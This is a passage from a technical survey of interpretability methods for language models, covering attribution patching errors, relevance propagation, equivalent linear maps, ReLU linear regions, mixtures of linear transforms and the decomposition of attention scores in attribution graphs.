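The estimate can also fail when effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true total of 0.1. If the estimate of the effect through later layers is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01. One way to reduce this problem is to block the gradient at each layer in turn and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

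### Averaging gradients and measuring curvature

Saturation is extreme when the score is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patch moves the model's predictions. Without a patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero for every component. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by averaging gradients at five points between the embeddings of the two prompts. The average still only approximates the effect of the patch, because the path runs through the embeddings rather than the patched activation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that these estimates also need a second prompt that lines up with the original.

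Hanna and colleagues scored the 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, kept those with high scores, and replaced the activations on the rest with activations from the second prompt. On a task of naming a capital's country, the connections chosen with averaged gradients recovered at least 0.2 more of the model's performance than those chosen with plain attribution patching, however many were kept. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching failed completely until it kept 1,000 connections. On the indirect-object task, a name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used, both estimates leveled off at about 0.6 when scored by the difference between the two names' logits, while exact patching exceeded 0.8. The averaged scores correlated better with exact patching than the plain scores did, but their errors were not consistently smaller.

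Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the tangent estimate as

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) - \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $a$. One more backward pass gives the first term on the right, and the remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch if $H$ changes smoothly. The curvature in $H$ comes from the whole later network. When they used only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, the errors exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. The two curvatures differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. So the shape of σ alone is a poor guide to when attribution patching will work.

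Dividing the patch into several steps and making a correction at each one helps when a single step is too large. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
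| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too costly |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. The results on factual recall are harder to explain. There the path does run through the patched activation, so the average slope should give the exact effect with enough steps. But the errors were 41% and 57% and barely fell as steps were added, which suggests that either the function is very uneven along the path or the error has a source other than curvature.

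The size of the second-order term divided by the size of the tangent estimate can warn that the estimate is unreliable, without exact patching. In GPT-2, one attention head that matters for repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The ratio is a rough general filter. In Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

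Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors in many neurons' estimated effects have the same sign. They patched a small representative sample of neurons, took the median error and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by it. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time checking the largest estimates. When they instead took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

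### Relevance propagation

The corrections so far start from the tangent, but relevance propagation replaces it with something close to the secant. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but changes how the backward pass treats the nonlinear steps. It holds the divisor in normalization constant, and also the factor $\Phi(z)$ in GELU, so GELU's slope at −1 becomes 0.159 instead of −0.083.

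Gates need a separate rule because multiplying slope by input counts their output twice. If a gate of 3 multiplies a value of 2, the output is 6, but this method credits 6 to the gate and another 6 to the value. Relevance propagation halves both slopes, so each gets 3. Another rule holds attention weights constant, though the experiments did not use it.

They compared the estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect-object task. The table gives the correlations for MLP outputs and for the residual stream.

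| Model | MLP, attribution patching | MLP, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The gains are large and require no extra passes, but are uneven. RelP was still mediocre on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, and was slightly worse than attribution patching for attention outputs in GPT-2 small (0.962 against 0.979). Correlation also does not measure errors of scale. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits of sparse autoencoder features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

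The GELU table suggests why a secant can work better here. Patches often make large changes, for which the tangent's estimate can be far too small or have the wrong sign. No theorem guarantees that the secant will do better, though, and the tangent is better for small changes.

Researchers have since used relevance propagation to find circuits of individual neurons and to trace effects through MLPs that they do not otherwise explain. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained sparse features to represent how fine-tuning had changed the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They then used relevance propagation through the original MLPs to find which features led the model to write "Wait". The scores pointed to features that promote hesitation words and features active on the formatting of the prompt. Removing both groups cut the frequency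 of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens in the model built with these features. This intervention is much stronger evidence than the scores alone.

### A whole model as one linear map

The freezing that turns Schug's network into a single linear map also works for ordinary transformers. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, observes that each nonlinear step in many current models has the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input. In Golden's notation, $x^*$ is the input of interest, and the steps become

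$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x^*)}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(x) = x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x^*).$$

For a gated MLP, Golden freezes the whole gate, and for attention, the softmax weights. Everything that remains is linear, and if the layers have no constant terms, the output vector that predicts the next token is exactly

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x^*)\,x_i^*,$$

with one matrix $J_i^{+}$ for each input token. Automatic differentiation computes these matrices if the software treats the frozen factors as constants.

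Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output. In RMSNorm, for example, scaling the input by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative in the direction of the input is zero, and so is the product of the Jacobian and the input. Freezing the divisor at its value for that input makes the product equal the output.

Golden applied the method to Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and to versions of Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek R1. In double precision, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$. Computing the matrices for a short prompt took 10 to 20 seconds.

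For this one input, the choice of basis no longer matters. If we write an input as a sum of features, $x = \sum_j f_j d_j$, a linear map $J$ gives $\sum_j f_j\,J d_j$, which has no interaction terms whatever directions $d_j we choose. The interactions remain in the frozen factors, which still depend on all the features together.

Golden then examined the matrices' singular vectors by finding the tokens closest to them. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading input directions matched words such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and some words with no clear relation to the prompt. The leading output directions matched plausible next words such as "most" and "first". In Qwen 3 14B, the directions were not readable until about layer 25 of 40. They then matched words like "highway", "exit" and "coast" before the model predicted "only".

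A few singular values were much larger than the rest. Across 100 short phrases, the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that the models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces.

### What the exact match shows

The match is exact by construction, because replacing $A(x)$ with $A(x^*)$ in any function of the form $A(x)\,x$ gives a linear map that equals the function at $x^*$. An error of $10^{-13}$ therefore confirms that the code froze the right factors, but it is no evidence that the matrix explains the network. For any nonzero input $x$ and output $y$, the rank-one matrix $y\,x^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$ exactly, even if $y$ came from a network with random weights.

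Different ways of freezing the same network also give different matrices. Consider a unit that multiplies $x_1 = 3$ by $x_2 = 2$. Freezing $x_1$ gives the map (0, 3), which attributes the whole output to $x_2$, while freezing $x_2$ gives (2, 0), which attributes it all to $x_1$. The halving rule in RelP gives (1, 1.5). All three maps output 6 for this input, but their input singular vectors point in different directions. Freezing the gate is a reasonable convention, but the resulting map omits any effect the input features had on the gate.

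Readable singular vectors are better evidence, because the construction does not guarantee them. The low stable rank is harder to interpret, because singular values describe how a matrix stretches every possible input, and this matrix is valid for only one. If that input has only a small component along the leading direction, directions with smaller singular values may produce most of the output.

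Golden also used the matrices to steer models. Golden computed one at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of unrelated prompts, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the matrix captures semantic representations. But a matrix with one dominant singular value produces nearly the same output direction, up to sign, for most inputs. The three published examples may therefore show much the same effect as adding a fixed vector, which is already a common way to steer models.

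### When the input changes

Golden says the matrices hold only at the input for which they were computed and differ greatly even a short distance away. He adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens with nothing in between. But replacing even one token is a large change that requires new matrices.

A frozen map therefore supports a statement such as "with these gates and attention weights, this feature added 1.2 to the score". It does not support "without this feature, the score would have been 1.2 lower", because removing the feature would also change the gates and weights. If the input changes by δ, the frozen map predicts a change of $A(x^*)\,\delta$ in the output and misses

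$$\big(A(x^*+\delta) - A(x^*)\big)(x^*+\delta).$$

Even for small changes, this error is usually proportional to δ, so it does not shrink relative to the predicted change. For a GELU neuron at −1, the frozen (secant) slope differs from the tangent slope by 0.242, the largest gap for any GELU input.

The tangent has a better guarantee. If the second derivative of a smooth function never exceeds $C$ in size between the old and new inputs, the tangent's error is at most $\tfrac12 C\delta^2$. For GELU, the second derivative is $\varphi(z)(2-z^2)$, which is largest at zero, where it is about 0.80. The error for one neuron is therefore at most $0.40\,\delta^2$. For a classic MLP with GELU, adding up the neurons bounds the error along an output direction $r$ by

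$$0.40\sum_i \lvert r\cdot o_i\rvert\,(w_i\cdot\delta)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is neuron $i$'s row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $o_i$ is its column of $W_{\text{out}}$.

When the neuron's input moves from −1 to −0.9, the error bound is 0.004 and the actual error is 0.0013. When the input moves from −1 to 2, the bound is 3.6, which is too loose to be useful because the output itself changes by only 2.1. For a whole network, the constants in the bound are hard to establish. Zhang and Wang estimated one from three points along each patch to bound the error left after their second-order correction. The bound held in 82% of the cases they tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

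ReLU has no second derivative at its corner, so this bound does not apply to it. Its tangent is exact as long as the neuron's input stays on the same side of zero. Once the input crosses, the error equals the distance past zero. A linearization of a ReLU network therefore stays exact until its input moves far enough to switch some neuron on or off.

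## Linear regions and mixtures of linear maps

Any input to a ReLU network turns some neurons on and leaves the rest off. For a fixed on/off pattern, ReLU is just multiplication by 1 or 0. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. A network with two hidden layers then computes

$$f(x) = W_3D_2\big(W_2D_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3 = Ax+b.$$

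The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, on which the network computes a single affine function. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the value entering each second-layer neuron is also affine in $x$, so that neuron is on when a linear inequality holds. The same holds for every later layer. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) uses this argument to prove that each such region is a convex polytope, the equivalent of a convex polygon in any number of dimensions.

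### Exact until a boundary

A region is a set of inputs, so it does not depend on the axes used to describe them. If $x = Qc$, the condition $w\cdot x + b > 0$ becomes $(Q^{\top}w)\cdot c + b > 0$. The coordinates and weights change, but the same inputs satisfy the condition. Since the matrix $A$ is the same throughout the region, adding one unit of a feature with direction $d_j$ adds $Ad_j$ to the output anywhere in it. An explanation in rotated directions is therefore exact inside a region and can fail only when the input crosses a boundary. This happened in the two-neuron layer, where deleting $u$ changed the effect of $v$.

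In a wide layer, almost any change crosses a boundary between linear regions. Suppose a layer has 3,072 ReLU neurons, the width of an MLP in GPT-2 small, and their inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Shifting every neuron's input by 0.1, up or down, switches about 4% of the neurons on or off, or roughly 120. The shift has to stay below about 0.0008 to switch fewer than one neuron on average.

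### Counting the regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron contributes one flat boundary, which is a line if the input has two dimensions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use a theorem by Zaslavsky to give the largest possible number of regions for $n$ neurons and $d$ input dimensions:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

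For $n = 10$ and $d = 2$, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. We can check it by drawing the lines one at a time. A new line crosses each of the $m$ existing lines once. These crossings divide the new line into $m+1$ pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. Ten lines therefore give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. Ten neurons have 1,024 conceivable on/off patterns, but most of them never occur in the plane.

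In high dimensions, there are far too many regions to list. With 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, as in one MLP of GPT-2 small, the formula gives a number with 749 digits. Depth can increase the count further, because a layer can fold its input so that later layers treat several parts of it alike. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Stacking ten such layers uses 20 neurons and produces 1,024 linear pieces on that interval, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) proves that the maximum number of regions also grows exponentially with depth in an idealized, piecewise linear transformer.

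*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

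A trained network can use fewer regions than these maxima allow. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, counted the regions in a toy classifier with two inputs and 45 neurons in its first layer. Before training, all constants were zero, so the 45 boundary lines passed through the origin and cut the plane into 90 wedges. Training raised the average to 573 regions, or 808 with batch normalization (a rescaling step common in image classifiers), out of a possible 1,036. Only 205 of the 573 regions, and 305 of the 808, contained any of the 20,000 training points.

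In a small transformer, many inputs share their linear region with few or no other inputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studied a two-layer ReLU transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained on sequences of brackets. Across 220,738 samples, the 256 neurons of the first MLP showed 67,313 different activation patterns, and those of the second showed 145,834. The second MLP averaged about 1.5 samples per pattern, so an explanation of one region would cover very little of the data.

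### The spline view

A spline is a function made of simple pieces joined together. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that ReLU networks and many related architectures are splines with affine pieces, and they propose explaining a classification by the piece that applies to the input. Each class has a template, its row of the matrix $A$, and the score for the class is the dot product of the input with the template, plus a constant. The template is also the gradient of the score, so for these networks the tangent at an input equals the score throughout the region where that piece applies.

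But the templates can leave out much of the computation, because switching neurons also changes the constant $b$. Balestriero and Baraniuk tested this on CIFAR-10. A network trained with constants and batch normalization classified 80.6% of test images correctly, but with the templates alone its accuracy fell to 34.6%. A network trained without constants or batch normalization reached 76.0% using only templates. So an exact list of feature directions and their effects can still miss most of what determines the answer if it leaves out the constant.

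They also measured the distance between two images as the share of a layer's neurons that are on for one image and off for the other. In later layers, an image's nearest neighbors mainly came from the same class, whatever their colors or shapes. In early layers, the neighbors looked much the same whether the network had been trained on correct labels, trained on shuffled labels or not trained at all. Regions in early layers therefore seem to reflect how images look more than what the network has learned.

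### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed regions as a basis for mechanistic interpretability. One of their reasons was that a direction can change its effect with scale. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, an image classifier changed its answer to cheetah, although the direction of the activations was the same. Scaling can have this effect because it moves the activations across boundaries. (In a ReLU network without constants, the regions are cones, and scaling never leaves one.)

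The proposed unit of explanation is a group of nearby regions with similar affine maps, rather than a single region. Each region has a "spline code" with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Codes that differ in few places usually belong to regions with similar maps. Feature directions can keep a stable meaning within a group, so the proposal limits where directions are valid but does not replace them.

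Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each. They grouped activations from GPT-2 small and the image classifier InceptionV1, and most groups had a single meaning. Grouping by spline code also produced groups with a single meaning, such as one that responded to decimal points in numbers and another that responded to spans of time. The spline code result is weak evidence for regions in particular, because nearby activations usually have similar codes anyway. They also used a standard factorization method to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 small. These directions were largely monosemantic, which suggests that some directions keep their meaning across many regions.

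They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This held in the trained classifier but not in an untrained one. The difference was small, though it grew in later layers. Finally, they predicted that scaling an activation would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. The result was mixed. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and zero, but many class changes occurred when they scaled the activation up, where boundaries were sparse.

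Black and colleagues are not sure the benefits of this approach outweigh its drawbacks. A spline code describes the whole activation, so grouping codes puts each input in one group and does not separate features that occur together. Black and colleagues also had no account of attention, which multiplies signals from different positions.

### Smooth activation functions

GELU and Swish have no switching point, so networks that use them have no sharp regions. Black and colleagues point to an extension by Balestriero and Baraniuk in which an input belongs to several regions with different probabilities, and the layer applies an average of the regions' affine maps weighted by those probabilities. For GELU, weighting the "on" line $z$ by $\Phi(z)$ and the "off" line 0 by $1-\Phi(z)$ gives exactly $z\,\Phi(z)$.

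This average is the secant from the previous section. Its weights change as soon as the input does, so unlike in a sharp region, the map is not guaranteed to stay fixed for any distance.

### When boundaries hardly matter

Crossing a boundary may change the map only slightly, or not at all. When neuron $i$ of a classic MLP switches on, the layer's matrix $A$ gains the term $o_i w_i^{\top}$, the product of the neuron's output and input weights, and the terms for thousands of other neurons stay the same. Stargalla and colleagues give a small network that computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. Its neurons divide the plane into five regions with nonzero area, but the network computes the same function, $-y$, on three of them, because crossing between them does not affect the output of later neurons. This is one reason the literature has six definitions of a linear region.

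Two networks with the same number of regions can therefore differ greatly in how nonlinear they are. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, measured nonlinearity by adding up how far the output departs from linear interpolation along a straight line between two inputs. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong. The density of regions rose steadily with width, but once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data, nonlinearity closely followed the test error and fell as width increased further. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise found that the gradients of neighboring regions point in much the same direction.

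These findings weaken the case for treating each region as a unit but make grouping regions more promising. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, for most of the MNIST networks it examined, one or ten representative linear maps were enough to preserve much of the accuracy. MNIST is an easy test, since a single linear classifier recognizes most digits, and the ResNet was an exception even on this test.

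Other methods group activations without using the network's affine pieces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activations of Gemma and Llama models into 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with a center and ten local directions. In one region, the center promotes words for genres and the local directions refine them into subgenres. The regions describe where activations lie, so the next layer is not guaranteed to be close to linear on any of them.

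Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, start from the network's output instead. For each token in the vocabulary, they define a concept as the set of final activation vectors that give that token the highest score. A flat boundary separates any two of these sets. The sets are exact for the last layer but do not explain how earlier layers produced the predicted token. Ma and Wolfinger also note that counting regions does not by itself make a network interpretable.

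### Mixtures of linear transforms

If many regions have similar maps, a small number of learned maps may be able to replace them. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, train a layer of this kind to predict an MLP's output from its input:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x.$$

Here $\phi$ is an activation function, and the vector $e_t$ and the constant $b_t$ determine whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. The matrix $V_t$ reduces the input to a few numbers, and $U_t$ turns these into an output. A sparsity penalty keeps most transforms inactive on any one input. The researchers call the layer a MOLT.

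One transform can replace many separate features. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a transcoder feature that represents a single fact, 6 + 9 = 5 modulo 10. If digits lie on a circle, adding 9 is a rotation, so one matrix can add 9 to any of the ten digits, whereas a transcoder with features of this kind needs a separate feature for each digit.

A transform is linear in any basis while its strength is fixed, but its strength depends on the whole input. If $\phi$ is ReLU, a MOLT is quadratic rather than linear wherever the same transforms are active, so it only loosely groups the linear regions of the MLP it replaces. A MOLT resembles Schug's sparsely gated neurons, but its matrices are larger and it imitates an existing MLP.

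Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar layer, called a Mixture of Decoders:

$$f(x) = \sum_n a_n\,W_n^{\top}z, \qquad z = \sigma(E^{\top}x), \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n).$$

Only a few of the coefficients $a_n$ are nonzero. All the transforms share the matrix $D$, and the vector $c_n$ rescales each output coordinate. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, so the transforms can have full rank without a separate large matrix for each. A set of 21,490 independent matrices for GPT-2 would have about 51 billion parameters, while the shared form has about 19 million. For gated MLPs, $z$ is the vector of gated hidden units.

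A Mixture of Decoders is less useful for following features through the MLP. Its linear maps act on $z$, which has already passed through a dense layer of neurons with their own activation function, so the interactions between input features in that layer remain unexplained. The layer also rescales along the coordinate axes of the residual stream, which the architecture does not privilege, so rotating the stream would change which maps the layer can represent.

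### Comparison with transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The MOLTs combined a few transforms of rank 512 with more of lower rank, down to 32. At equal L0 and with equal numbers of parameters, the MOLTs had significantly lower reconstruction error than the transcoders. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation (32 times the parameters and 32 times the training steps). The error of the largest transcoders, which had about 10 million features, seemed to be leveling off, though Lindsey and colleagues say this could be due to poor tuning.

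L0 favors MOLTs in this comparison because it counts a transform of rank 512 as one active unit, just like a transcoder feature that writes along one direction, even though the transform involves about 500 times as many weights. Equal L0 therefore does not mean that the two explanations are equally short. The comparison at equal parameters and the difference in computation do not have this problem.

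They also compared Jacobians, which describe how a layer responds to very small changes in its input. In an 18-layer model, MOLTs matched the original MLP's Jacobians substantially better than transcoders did at the same L0. The match worsened as the transcoders grew, but was more stable for MOLTs.

Part of the reason is a limit on rank. If a transcoder's active features have encoder vectors $w_i$ and output directions $d_i$, its Jacobian is

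$$J = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{active}} d_i\,w_i^{\top}.$$

Each term has rank one, so the rank of $J$ is at most the number of active features. With 50 active features, the transcoder can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions. If the original Jacobian acted equally strongly in all 768 directions of GPT-2 small, its best rank-50 approximation would have a cosine similarity to it of $\sqrt{50/768}$, about 0.26. Real Jacobians act more strongly in some directions than in others, so the limit is usually less severe. The rank of a MOLT's Jacobian can be as high as the sum of its active transforms' ranks, so ten active transforms of rank 64 allow a rank of up to 640.

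Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers across four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At equal sparsity and matched parameter counts, their mixtures raised the models' loss less than transcoders did. The mixtures also did about as well as existing methods on 34 tests of whether individual units detect or steer particular properties of text. The sparsity figure is again incomplete because it counts only the active transforms, not the dense vector $z$, which has 3,072 entries in GPT-2.

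### What the transforms mean

The conditions that activate a MOLT transform are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Lindsey and colleagues found one transform that is active on periods and another on Spanish text. A transform's effect is harder to interpret. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly. These lists were difficult to interpret, probably because the weights also contain strong connections between features that interfere with each other.

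Lindsey and colleagues had more success on individual prompts, using graphs that show which features influenced others and through which transforms. Some transforms performed computations they could interpret. But many connections ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is" or "Assistant", and some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that carried the effect of a "France" feature on a "Paris" feature. The graphs were also more unwieldy than those built from transcoders. They conclude that MOLTs are promising but that it is too early to call them strictly preferable. They did not directly compare MOLTs with the Mixture of Decoders, though they suspect that their low-rank transforms encourage narrower, more interpretable roles.

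## Softmax attention and normalization

A transformer has two more nonlinear steps, the softmax in attention and the division in normalization. Neither acts on neurons one at a time, so a description in rotated directions has no special disadvantage. Features still affect one another, because softmax divides by a sum over all the positions a head can attend to, and normalization divides by the length of the whole activation vector.

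### Scores as sums over pairs of features

With $M = W_Q^{\top}W_K/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score of position $s$ as seen from position $t$, before the softmax, is $S_{ts} = x_t^{\top}M\,x_s$. Suppose we write each vector as a sum of features, $x_t = \sum_i f_i(t)\,d_i$, and count the dictionary's constant vector and its reconstruction error as two extra terms. Then

$$S_{ts} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\,f_j(s)\;\big(d_i^{\top}M\,d_j\big).$$

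Each term pairs a feature on the query side (position $t$, which receives information) with a feature on the key side (position $s$, which supplies it). As with a bilinear MLP, the split is exact for any directions that add up to the vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out this double sum for sparse autoencoder features, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar sum over pairs of components of the weights. The split also works with rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, but $M$ then depends on the distance between the two positions.

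The drawback is again the number of terms. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions. A few feature pairs may dominate, but *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that a score can also depend on the balance between positive and negative terms, and that these cases still have no readable description.

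The split also depends on the chosen features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds a small subspace of a head's query space for each of several properties, then subtracts the query's projection onto each subspace in turn to see how much of the score that subspace explains. If two subspaces overlap, whichever is subtracted first gets credit for the shared part. A sparse autoencoder avoids this ambiguity because its encoder fixes each feature's strength, but a different autoencoder would give a different split.

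### What softmax preserves

Dividing the attention weights of two positions cancels the sum in softmax's denominator, so

$$\log\frac{A_{ts}}{A_{tr}} = S_{ts} - S_{tr}.$$

A pair of features that adds 2 to the score of position $s$ therefore multiplies this ratio by $e^2$, about 7.4, regardless of the other features. The log-ratio of attention to two positions is a sum of contributions from feature pairs, just like the scores.

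Attention weights, unlike attention scores, are not sums of contributions from feature pairs. In an example with three positions, the scores of the second and third are fixed at 0, and three feature pairs each add 2 to the score of the first.

| Score of the first position | Its share of attention | Gain from the last 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
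| 6 | 0.995 | 0.03 |

The three pairs contribute equally to the score, but the one we count first is credited with 0.45 of the share and the one we count last with 0.03. Deleting any one pair from the full set lowers the share by only 0.03, which makes each look unimportant, but deleting all three lowers it by 0.66.

Softmax also makes each position's share depend on the scores of the other positions. Suppose the first position has a score of 4 and a share of 0.96, and some feature then raises the third position's score from 0 to 6. The first position's share falls to 0.12, even though its score and the features that determine it haven't changed. The ratio of its share to the second position's is still about 55.

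We can also calculate how a score affects the head's output. Let $v_s = W_O W_V x_s$ be what position $s$ would contribute at full attention, and let $o_t$ be the head's output, the weighted average of these vectors. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial S_{ts}} = A_{ts}\,(v_s - o_t).$$

Raising a position's score moves the output toward that position's vector $v_s$. The effect is small when the position gets almost no attention, and also when it gets almost all of it, because the output is then already close to $v_s$. This saturation makes attribution patching miss important attention heads.

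### Freezing the attention pattern

The usual way to avoid softmax's nonlinearity is to freeze the attention weights, as Golden did. Feature $j$ at position $s$ then adds $A_{ts}\,f_j(s)\,W_OW_V\,d_j$ to the head's output at position $t$, and these contributions add up exactly in any basis.

When a head's attention weights are held constant, the explanation shows what information the head moved but not why that information came from that position. A query-side feature that made the head attend to a particular word receives no attribution, because it affected the output only through those weights.

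Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, froze attention weights and normalization divisors to draw attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) froze the same quantities. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central, and reported that on many other prompts freezing made their graphs "essentially useless". They documented two such failures in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

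One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph had strong edges from features for "Sally" on the earlier token to features that promote "Sally" as the output. It correctly shows that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it leaves out the interesting step. Models usually complete such repetitions with induction heads, which attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Researchers had already explained these heads in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues said one might even consider the new result a regression.

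The other prompt asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", but did not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found by hand three features that seemed to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features mattered. The researchers could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

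### Crediting attention to pairs of features

Four months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added the missing part by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features and listing the largest. They also calculated how much of each edge in the graph passed through each head, to find which heads' scores to examine.

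Finding the relevant heads is hard with transcoder features, because the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. Their graphs explain attention better, but they lose the linear treatment of MLPs that transcoders provide, so their attributions through MLPs may hold only very near the prompt studied.

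On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered two steps. First, some heads copy information from "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Their scores come mainly from features for first names on the query side and features for titles before names ("Aunt", "Mr.") on the key side. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where these heads computed their scores. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. This is strong evidence for the second step, since the intervention did not change the information the heads carry.

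The intervention had to cover roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate when one head stops attending to "Sally".

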